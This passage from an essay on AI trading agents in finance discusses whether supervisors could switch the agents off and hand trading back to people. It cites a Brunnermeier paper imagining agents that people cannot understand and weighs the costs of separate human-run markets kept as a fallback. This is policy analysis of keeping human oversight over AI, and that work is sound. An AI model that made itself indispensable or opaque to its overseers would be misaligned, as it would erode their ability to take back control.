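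Pressing the switch also assumes that someone else can take over. The few firms that went back to manual trading in May 2010 could not keep up, and firms that have since replaced their traders would presumably do worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole meeting in August 2026, the economist Markus Brunnermeier considers a future in which AI agents understand how people think but people cannot understand the agents. He argues that preparing for this would require separate markets that preserve a human fallback, and simpler, more robust rules for central banks.

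Separate markets for people and agents would give people somewhere to trade if supervisors switched the agents off. They would also cost money every day, because splitting buyers and sellers between two markets makes each less liquid, and trading through people is slower and more expensive. Investors would have good reason to use the cheaper automated market in normal times, so the human market might have few practised traders left in an emergency. Keeping it ready would probably require a subsidy or a rule that sends some ordinary trading there.
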